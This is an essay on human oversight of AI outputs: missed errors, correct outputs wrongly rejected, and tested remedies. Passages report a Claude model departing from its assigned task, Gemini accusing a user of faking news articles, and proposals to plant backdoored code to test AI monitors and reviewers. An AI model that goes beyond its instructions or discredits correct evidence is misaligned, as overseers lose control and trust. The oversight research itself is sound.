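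The scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the hexagonal structure and away from the layered one. The agents then found and corrected a bias in how the software chose new points. On another occasion, the scientist saw in a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, although the minimum step was supposed to be 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the software was not applying it, so looking up the setting would not have revealed the problem.

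Both catches relied partly on knowing what the experiment was supposed to do. The scientist knew this independently of the agents, having given them their objectives. An overseer who learned a whole subject from AI would still know what they had asked for, but this would not help them judge whether a result was true.

The agents caught some of the scientist's errors too, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. According to Luthra and colleagues, agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense.

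### A body part that does not exist

In May 2024 Google researchers released a paper on Med-Gemini, a group of AI models for medicine. One example in the paper, a model's report on a head scan, included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood). But there are no basilar ganglia. The model had combined the names of the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

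The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). The error also appeared in a Google blog post. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told the company.

Doctors learn about the basal ganglia in medical school, so the medical reviewers almost certainly knew the right term. Moore had the same knowledge and used it to catch the error. The error resembles the Moses illusion, since "basilar" looks and sounds much like "basal". However, many of the authors may never have read that line, and anyone who did notice the word could have dismissed it as a typo.

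Google first called the error a typo. It later said that "basilar" is a common mistranscription of "basal" that Med-Gemini had learned from its training data. If so, people made the error first, and some clinicians may have seen it in medical notes so often that it looked normal. Google also maintained that the error didn't change the meaning, since the model had found a real abnormality that had been missed. Maulin Shah, a medical information officer at a large American hospital group, told The Verge that such errors are "super dangerous".

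### References that passed peer review

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It published a list of 100 invented citations from just over 50 of those papers. At least three reviewers had assessed each one.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 citations by their most prominent fault. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and another 27 mixed real and false details. For example, one credited a paper to nine researchers who had published together in 2020 but had not written it. Others included a working link to an unrelated paper. A hurried reviewer might have accepted such a citation after recognising the names, finding the title relevant or seeing that the link worked.

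Reviewers probably did not look this closely, though. One citation listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", which should have looked wrong to anyone who read it. Ansari concludes that reviewers do not usually check citations. If so, nobody checked most of these errors for implausibility, and the misses are weak evidence about how well such checks work.

The papers' authors were better placed to notice the errors, since they should have known which works they had read. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that some authors may have given an AI a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. Deloitte's staff had used AI for much the same job. People may check this work lightly because they think of it as formatting, but the AI is also supplying facts.

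An earlier preprint had cited one invented computer-vision paper, though its authors later corrected the reference list. Ansari suggests that an AI learned the false citation from that preprint. Alternatively, two groups of authors might have used similar models that produced the same false citation. Either way, a reviewer who searched for the title could have found it in the preprint and concluded that the paper was real.

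Later audits looked for invented references more systematically. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) compared the references in accepted papers with several databases and searched the web for any that did not match. About one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented, a category that included real works with largely wrong author lists. Scanning each paper once cost about four US cents.

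Invented references seem to be growing more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at a computing-education conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

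Automated lookups can raise many false alarms, however. The audit of computing-education papers began with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a much larger overestimate. The first version of that study could not trace 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers and took this as evidence of widespread invention. A more careful audit of the same papers found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Most of the untraced works existed, but the first version failed to match them because it extracted citations from PDF text. Automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine references that combined real and false details, and the other seven were found only because someone read the entries.

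### A football match that never took place

Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report that supported banning the Israeli club's fans. It mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a parliamentary committee that the two clubs had never played each other, The Jewish Chronicle reports. That day, West Ham played Olympiacos and Maccabi played in Poland, according to Torre News' *UK police admit using AI-generated evidence to ban Israeli football fans*.

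Officers researching Maccabi's earlier matches got the fixture from Microsoft's Copilot and included it without further checks, according to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*. English and Israeli clubs both play in European competitions, so a match between them would have sounded ordinary to an officer who knew football in general. A West Ham supporter might have remembered who the club really played that week, and anyone could have checked a fixture list. Mann could have exposed the error in either of these ways.

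Another disadvantage for people who read the police report was that the claim appeared to come from police intelligence. Even the chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave MPs the wrong source, first blaming "social media scraping" and later a Google search, before acknowledging in January 2026 that the match came from Copilot. According to This is The Coast, the committee found that others in the force had already known this. Readers who don't know that a claim came from an AI have no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that AI makes.

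The false match was one item in a report of eight or nine pages, and Guildford initially stood by the rest. But an official inspection found wider problems with how the force had checked its intelligence, according to the home secretary's statement in Westminster Brief.

### Did first-hand knowledge make the difference?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that people catch an error when they have specific, first-hand knowledge of the matter and miss it when they know only what a right answer generally looks like.

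| Error | What exposed it | Where that knowledge came from | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented law book | Familiarity with a small field | Work in that field | Implausibility, then confirmation by the supposed author |
| Factor of two | How a drift chamber works | Experience with detectors | Implausibility and reasoning |
| Circular argument | One count cannot measure two things | General reasoning about measurement | Reasoning |
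| Drifting measurements | What the experiment was for | The scientist's own objectives | Implausibility |
| "Basilar ganglia" | Brain anatomy | Medical training | Probably implausibility |
| Invented references | No matching publication | Databases and web searches | Lookup |
| Invented match | The clubs' past fixtures | Memory or a fixture list | Unclear |

The law book fits the hypothesis best. The citation would look right to readers who knew only that law professors write books about the rule of law, but Rudge knew the field in detail. The football match probably fits too.

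"Basilar ganglia" is an exception, because doctors who missed it would have had the same knowledge as the neurologist who caught it. "Firstname Lastname" is another, because people can see that it is wrong without any expertise. People can also sometimes catch an error by reasoning from general principles, as with the circular argument.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is more convincing. Specific knowledge increases the number of errors a person *could* catch (*k* in the toy model), but to catch them, the person also has to read the relevant passage and use what they know (*u*).

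General familiarity can also make people overestimate how much they know. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves soon discover whether they understand it, because they can't finish the change if they don't. A programmer who reviews an AI's change may approve it without discovering that they misunderstood it.

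Six cases can't establish even the weaker version. Anyone who catches an error has some knowledge that exposed it, and it is easy to call that knowledge "specific" afterwards. Rudge, Moore and Mann were also examining other people's documents, whereas Deloitte's staff and the police wanted to finish their own, and outsiders may read more critically. But Young and the X-ray scientist caught errors in work they had commissioned themselves, so someone doesn't have to be an outsider to catch an error.

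A better test would first measure what readers know and then show them all the same errors, as some of the experiments with planted errors did.

None of the six cases clearly involves someone who lost independent knowledge by learning from AI. People seem to have missed the errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, did not use it, or did not look. But news reports and official inquiries seldom record what people believed earlier or where they learned it, so such a loss could have gone unnoticed.

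### Why cases cannot give a catch rate

We know about these errors because someone eventually caught them. An error that everyone accepts never becomes a case, so a collection of cases can't show what share of errors people catch. It also likely overrepresents errors that look wrong to at least one reader. If a whole profession learned the same false claim from AI, nobody in it would find the claim implausible, and the error would probably stay out of the collection.

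The Deloitte report gives some idea of how much a first reader can miss. Rudge listed about 20 errors, according to Above the Law. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025) reports that a later review found 59 potentially inaccurate references. Dividing 20 by 59 would not give a reliable catch rate, because Rudge's list also included other kinds of errors and some of the 59 references may have been sound. Rudge was also under no obligation to find every error.

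Detailed logs also omit errors that nobody caught. In the third X-ray experiment, the scientist caught 26% of the logged errors that the specialised agents introduced. If just as many errors had gone unnoticed, the scientist would have caught 13% of the total.

Published documents can also understate how well people check for errors. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some citations before the report came out, and if a careful author deletes an invented reference before publication, even a scan of every published paper will miss it. A conference could measure its reviewers' catch rate by scanning all submissions, withholding the results until reviewers had finished, and counting how many of the invented references they had reported.

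The kinds of errors in the record are also unrepresentative, because an auditor can show that a book doesn't exist much more easily than that a report misrepresents a real one. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, Rudge had also noticed that the report cited colleagues' books for conclusions inconsistent with their work. Finding such errors requires someone who has read the books, and the automated audits of references were not designed to detect them.

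Two checkers working separately can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 of the first checker's 20. The second checker appears to catch about half of all errors, so there are probably about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, which leaves about 5. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

But the estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. Suppose both learned the subject from the AI that wrote the document, and the document contains 20 more errors that they both believe. Neither would flag any of these, so the estimate would still be 5 when the true number was 25.

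Case reports also leave out most false alarms. If an academic doubts that a colleague's book exists, looks it up and finds it in the library, newspapers have no reason to report it.

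## Correct outputs rejected as implausible

When a correct output conflicts with what an overseer believes, the implausibility check produces a false alarm. The overseer may lose only a few minutes checking the output, but they may also replace a right answer with a wrong one or dismiss a discovery.

### Why better AI makes false alarms matter more

The experts who scored teaching videos objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct scores. How far to trust an objection from someone with these rates depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

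share of flags that are right = *he* / [*he* + *f*(1 − *e*)].

When 20% of outputs are wrong, the share of rejected outputs that are wrong is 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.080), or 52%. When 1% are wrong, the share is 0.0044 / (0.0044 + 0.099), or 4%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Flags for each error found |
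|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 88 | 80 | 52% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4 | 99 | 4% | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.44 | 99.9 | 0.4% | 228 |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. In the middle row, an overseer who verifies each flag does 24 lookups for every error they find, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for routine emails. An overseer who substitutes their own answer without verifying would correct at most 4 or 5 errors and could spoil 99 correct outputs. Shi and colleagues measured this risk in their comparison of people and models.

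To keep 52% of flags right when only one output in a hundred is wrong, the overseer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.4% while still catching as many errors. Flagging only the most implausible outputs wouldn't achieve this, because the overseer would also catch fewer errors. With the same ability to tell good outputs from bad, an overseer who reduced false alarms to 1% would catch only about 12% of errors, and nine in ten of their flags would still be mistaken.

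Experience may push overseers in that direction anyway. Someone who looks up every doubt and finds that the AI was right 96% of the time has good reason to take the next doubt less seriously. Overseers also usually discover a false alarm as soon as they look something up, but may not hear about a missed error for months, if ever. Because they see the wasted effort of flagging more clearly than its benefits, they may stop flagging even when their doubts are strong.

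Other people can add to this pressure. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they learned the AI's error rate. The AI was right in both cases when it disagreed with the radiologist, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a wrong output. But a radiologist who expects to be blamed for disagreeing with the AI may stop doing so, or may order an unnecessary scan.

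### People who give correct advice too little weight

Despite these pressures, people often reject advice they would do better to follow. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an experiment in which online participants were paid to mark statements true or false accurately. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

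If a calibrated AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, someone who always follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When the AI was confident, participants were right significantly less often than this, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

The obvious explanation is that people distrust AI, but Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. Their mistake was to give their own impressions too much. In a made-up example, an AI rates a statement 90% likely to be false, but a reader's own impression is that it is true. If the reader's impressions are right 65% of the time, the statement is still 83% likely to be false. A reader who believes their impressions are right 95% of the time will put this at 32% and reject the AI's answer. (The example assumes that true and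 false statements are equally common and that the two sources make unrelated mistakes.)

At least 7.7% of participants' wrong classifications came from errors in combining their own judgement with the AI's. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, although this did little harm to their own judgements. The same person can therefore check less carefully because an AI is available and still overrule it too often. The result differs from earlier experiments with radiologists, in which Agarwal and other colleagues attributed excessive overruling to too little confidence in the AI.

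The best arrangement they found was to accept the AI's answer automatically when the AI was confident and give people the uncertain statements along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference. The researchers then calculated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would handle a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. The gain in accuracy over leaving everything to the AI would be negligible.

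This is a strong argument against having laypeople review every claim an accurate AI makes, but it depends on the AI staying calibrated. A model might be confidently wrong about a new kind of statement, and a process that automatically accepts confident answers would let all of those errors through.

Clinicians also leave correct advice unused. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. However, the researchers carefully prepared the prompts for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Some physicians may never have received the correct answer, so the trial can't show how often they saw it and overruled it.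 The mammography experiment provides more direct evidence, because even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating after 17.7% of correct suggestions.

### Ozone readings that looked like a fault

A famous case of correct readings being flagged as errors predates modern AI. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978. In the popular version of the story, NASA missed the ozone hole because its software threw out the low readings. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* still says scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

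The software did not discard the readings, as Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, explained in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim 1990). It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (a measure of total ozone overhead) as possibly wrong, because nobody had reliably measured less than that before 1983. McPeters traced the myth that the readings were discarded to a colleague who had not been directly involved at the time and gave a mistaken answer in a television interview.

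The flag also had a technical purpose. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), the software calculated ozone levels by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard atmospheric profiles. These profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

Processing was running about nine months late, so NASA reached the October 1983 data in mid-1984 (accounts differ on the month). The number of flags jumped. The team first suspected a fault in the ageing satellite but quickly ruled it out. They then checked the readings against a ground instrument at the South Pole that had a good record. The ground instrument showed about 300 units, a normal value, while the satellite showed less than 180.

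The ground instrument was wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew the data. Nobody suspected this at first because 300 was the value everyone expected. Whenever two sources disagree, an implausibility check is biased toward the one that gives the expected answer. The two instruments were independent, as good verification requires, but an independent source can still be wrong.

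Better evidence existed but did not reach the team. Halley Bay's measurements were not in the international archive. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low values. The letter went to a different NASA centre, and the relevant data were still unprocessed. Shigeru Chubachi had found low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984. The scientist Martin Heimann writes in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) that other participants told Chubachi to check the instrument's calibration.

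New data from the South Pole, sent directly to NASA in October 1984, matched the satellite readings. By December the team had submitted a conference abstract reporting the low values, five months before Farman's paper appeared.

Farman remembered NASA's part less favourably. In an interview quoted in another comment on Schmidt's article, he said that NASA was flagging about 70% of its October data but "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters, who have their own reputations to defend, write that the team found the problem within hours. The abstract supports them on the main point, and Farman thought that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985. Both accounts therefore contradict the story that NASA learned of the low values from Farman's paper.

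### A proof that contradicted a field

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the classical methods take about *n*³ steps. For decades, computer scientists improved on these methods only slightly, and many assumed that no method could lower either exponent. Bill Gasarch called both assumptions "widely believed" in a note he drafted two years before the refutation and later printed in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

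An AI model proved both assumptions false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. These disprove the assumptions, which ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small. The improvement has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and the method has enormous fixed overhead.

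The experts had reasons for their belief. Many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. Researchers had also shown that dozens of other problems were tied to these two, so that a real improvement on one would carry over to others, and each failure on a related problem counted as further evidence. But failures are weaker evidence when everyone has tried similar methods. Fast matrix multiplication, a standard tool for such problems, seemed helpful only when the input was dense, while the hard cases required a sparse set of answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried an approach like the one that worked, but with other algebraic identities. The AI succeeded with an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981.

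An Anthropic employee had told an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions based on a problem related to 3SUM, without asking it to attack 3SUM itself. The model instead found a fast method for the related problem, producing 16 million tokens (word fragments) of output without human input. An overseer checking whether the model had followed instructions might have had reason to reject the result, both because it was off task and because it contradicted what researchers in the field believed.

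Anthropic showed the method to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They worked through it, simplified it and extended it. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model wrote out the main results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Lean only has to check that the formal statements match the paper's claims. That is much easier than checking the argument, and it doesn't require the reader to find the conclusion believable.

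Gasarch publicly assumed that the proofs were correct while experts examined them. He also proposed replacing the old belief about 3SUM with a weaker one, that no method can get below *n*^1.5, "at least until AI gives" a method that does. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow responded similarly that month when OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerned how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles, is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow accepted the result without having verified the proof, citing a Lean proof and simpler versions that two other researchers had already written.

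A checkable proof can also overcome doubts raised by how an argument looks. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, struck the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found irrelevant citations, unexplained steps and a bizarre central construction. In a student's paper, these would be good reasons to expect a mistake. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, was nevertheless "pretty sure" that the proof was right, because it had a Lean certificate (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

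These public reactions came after experts or computers had checked the work, so they don't show what the same people would have thought of an unchecked claim. Most would probably have dismissed it, and usually they would have been right to. Before 2026, a claimed refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis was far more likely to be wrong than right.

### Strange moves in Go and chess

Game players have no proof to consult when a machine makes a strange move. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where, by the usual principles, it would give away too much territory along the side. Cade Metz reported in Wired that one commentator called the move very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo and then helped DeepMind test it, was also puzzled at first but came to see the move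 as beautiful.

AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000, so the commentators' surprise accurately reflected how people play. They were wrong to assume that a move no strong player would make is a bad one. That assumption works well for human players, whose odd moves are usually mistakes, but it is less reliable for a system that has also learned by playing against itself.

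AlphaGo won the game, which changed many minds about the move. The win was only indirect evidence, because a player can win despite a bad move. Commentators could also study how the stone helped later in the game, but this again required judgement.

A 1997 chess match is often cited as the reverse case. IBM's Deep Blue was losing near the end of its first game against Garry Kasparov when it made a rook move with no apparent purpose. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later told Nate Silver that a bug had prevented the program from choosing a move, so it had picked one at random. According to Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and an assistant looked for a reason and found that the more natural move would have led to checkmate many moves later. They concluded that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead.

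The account of the bug comes from Deep Blue's developers, who were in a position to know. Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. He won the first game, then lost the second after resigning in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. Some writers link that loss to the rook move in the first game, but Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him. His complaints at the time were about the second game, in which the machine passed up an obvious gain for a subtler plan that he thought looked human.

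Even if the move had no effect on the match, the reported explanation shows how an implausibility check can fail. Kasparov noticed that the move was odd, but if he thought the machine could see further than he could, he could take the oddness as evidence of depth. An overseer who respects a system enough can explain away almost any error this way. AlphaGo's commentators had the opposite problem, because a good move looked to them like a mistake. Neither they nor Kasparov could tell a blunder from a brilliant move by how strange it felt.

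Kasparov asked during the match to see the machine's logs, but IBM released them only later. A record of how the program chose the rook move would have been better evidence than the move's strangeness. Overseers of AI systems can likewise use logs and tests as evidence, if someone keeps them and lets overseers see them.

### AI checkers with old information

An AI that checks claims can also raise false alarms. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so a true report of a later event may clash with what it learned. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, while the model kept answering that it was 2024. When he showed it news articles from 2025, it accused him of faking them and pointed to supposed signs that they were AI-generated. He then realised he had left its web search off. With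 search on, the model checked the date and apologised.

The model checked plausibility against outdated knowledge. It also used its confidence in the old belief to discredit the new source, as people sometimes do with unwelcome evidence. More reasoning didn't help until the model could look something up.

A low average false-alarm rate can hide frequent rejection of true claims about surprising recent events. Suppose an AI fact-checker reviews 1,000 true claims, 20 of which concern surprising events that happened after its training. If it rejects 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980, its false-alarm rate is 2.5% overall but 75% for the surprising events. A second model trained on text from the same period would probably reject many of the same claims, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that the rejected claims are false.

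A model can also reject its own correct work. After the 3SUM paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models an earlier, unfinished set of notes and a few research papers, and led them through the argument step by step. Both reached the refutation but doubted it because the conclusion seemed too extraordinary. They had learned the field's belief along with its methods. An AI checker that shares its users' mistaken assumptions may help them reject outputs that could correct those assumptions.

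### What put the rejections right

Doubts about correct outputs ended soonest when someone could test the output without relying on the belief it contradicted. The 3SUM hypothesis had stood for decades, but leading bloggers in the field treated it as false within weeks of a checkable disproof. Gemini stopped rejecting correct information after a search.

Checking a flagged output only helps if the source used for the check is correct, though. NASA took about four months longer to verify its flagged readings because it first compared them with data from a faulty instrument. It could correct the mistake because its software had kept the readings. If the software had discarded them, as the popular story claims, there would have been nothing for new measurements from the South Pole to confirm. An overseer who rejects an AI's output can likewise keep a copy and note the reason, so that someone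 can return to it if better evidence turns up.

Chubachi's result fared worse. The people who doubted it at the conference had no instrument of their own to check it against, and the paper attracted little notice until Farman's group reported the same thing from another station. In the fact-checking experiment, too, the researchers could identify mistaken rejections only because they already had the right answers.

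Like the cases of missed errors, these cases can't show how often rejections last. They do suggest looking for lasting rejections in work where an AI is often right but no proof, measurement or later event will soon settle a disagreement. For example, an overseer who doubts an AI's judgement about which research direction is promising may drop the idea and never find out whether it would have worked, whereas an overseer who doubts a drug dose can look it up.

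## Trials of ways to keep the check independent

An overseer may miss an AI's error because they don't use what they know, or because what they know came from the AI. Most remedies that researchers have tested address only the failure to use knowledge. These include cognitive forcing, incentives with feedback, and showing people evidence without a verdict.

In the toy model, with the same numbers as before, an overseer who got nine-tenths of their beliefs from the AI and uses only half of what they know catches 8% of errors. Getting them to use everything they know would raise this to 17%. Replacing half of the AI-derived beliefs with independent ones would raise it to 19%, even if they still used only half of what they knew.

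### Judging separately and then combining

When people see an AI's answer as advice, they have to work out when to trust it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with one they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without advice from the AI.

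Berger and colleagues took ten existing datasets in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice, and calculated what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of unaided people. The datasets contained over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

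Every question had two possible answers, so the tree overrules the AI only when both people contradict it. If each person is right with probability *p*, and nobody's mistakes are related, then

catch rate = *p*², and false-alarm rate = (1 − *p*)².

A single person who is right 70% of the time and overrules the AI whenever they disagree would catch 70% of its errors and reject 30% of its correct answers. Two such people in the tree would catch only 49% of the errors but reject only 9% of the correct answers.

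The data show the same trade-off. The table covers cases in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's.

| | Advised person | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Unaided individuals caught more of the AI's errors than advised people did. An organisation that mainly wants to catch rare, serious errors could therefore do worse with the tree.

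Part of the reason is that people and the AI sometimes make the same errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. These cases were probably hard for both people and AI.

The tree also takes more human work, because the first person has to judge every case from scratch and a second person is needed in roughly 20–49% of cases. It also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 51% of the time, and the tree did worse than some forms of advice with explanations. The tree would be hard to use for a report or a computer program, where two good answers seldom match.

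Berger and colleagues suggest that keeping the judgements separate may also protect people's skills, but they didn't follow people over months of work, so their data can't show this. The tree also doesn't make the knowledge behind the judgements independent. If the first person learned the subject from the AI, they may repeat its error without seeing its answer, and the agreement would count as confirmation.

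### Teaching people where an AI fails

An overseer who knows where an AI tends to fail can check its outputs in those areas and spend less time on the rest. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people the weak points of GPT-3.5-turbo, but this did not help them answer multiple-choice questions more accurately with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

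They first checked whether the models' errors formed patterns worth teaching. They sorted test questions by topic and calculated two figures for each group:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that it was wrong at least one time in three. These groups covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Someone who had learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would have had no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors.

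The researchers then tested whether software could find these patterns without the topic labels. The simplest method was to show GPT-4o a model's wrong answers and ask what they had in common. At its best, this method came close to describing the known patterns accurately. The clustering method that Mozannar and colleagues used was less accurate, so their participants may have studied poor descriptions.

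Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the lessons, using the same descriptions, with 20 people who were doctoral students or their friends. Participants read 20 questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied the descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting where the AI would fail.

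Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. The trial had no untaught group, so some of the overall improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

These lessons give people some independent knowledge, because the descriptions are based on scored tests of the model. But that knowledge is about the AI, not the subject. A pharmacist could learn from the lessons to verify doses for children, but not which dose is wrong. The knowledge also goes out of date, so someone would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

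### Planted errors as a routine test

Airports have long used planted errors to monitor people who search for something rare. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). People miss more threats when threats seldom appear, so the planted images may improve vigilance as well as measure it.

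At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the planted images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, and others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners would therefore probably catch less than 88% of real threats. Comparisons between screeners are more reliable, since those who catch more planted threats also do better in a certification test.

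A testing programme also needs someone to collect and use the results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American airports had submitted incomplete data every year from 2009 to 2014. When the Transportation Security Administration did analyse several months of results, it concluded that the planted images kept screeners vigilant but were of little use for designing their training.

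In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose similar tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They also warn that reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test.

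If testers plant only errors they invented, rather than errors the AI has made, the test won't reveal that overseers have lost their independence. Suppose a hospital invents a wrong dose for a drug that its AI gets right. A pharmacist who learned the dose from the AI will catch this error. In the toy model, an overseer who got nine-tenths of their beliefs from the AI would catch 60% of such invented errors but only 17% of the AI's own.

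A better test would include mistakes the AI has made in practice. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest reusing past AI errors that people corrected. Those will leave out the errors that reviewers tend to believe, so the hospital should also include errors found in other ways, such as through laboratory results or patients' complaints.

### How many planted errors a test needs

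Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a pharmacist's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40% over a year. It plants one set of errors at the start and a different set at the end. Assume that both sets are equally difficult and that each catch or miss is independent of the others. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and a 20% risk of overlooking a fall of this size. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is about

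(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1,

or 95 after rounding up, which makes 190 in total. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two accepted risks.

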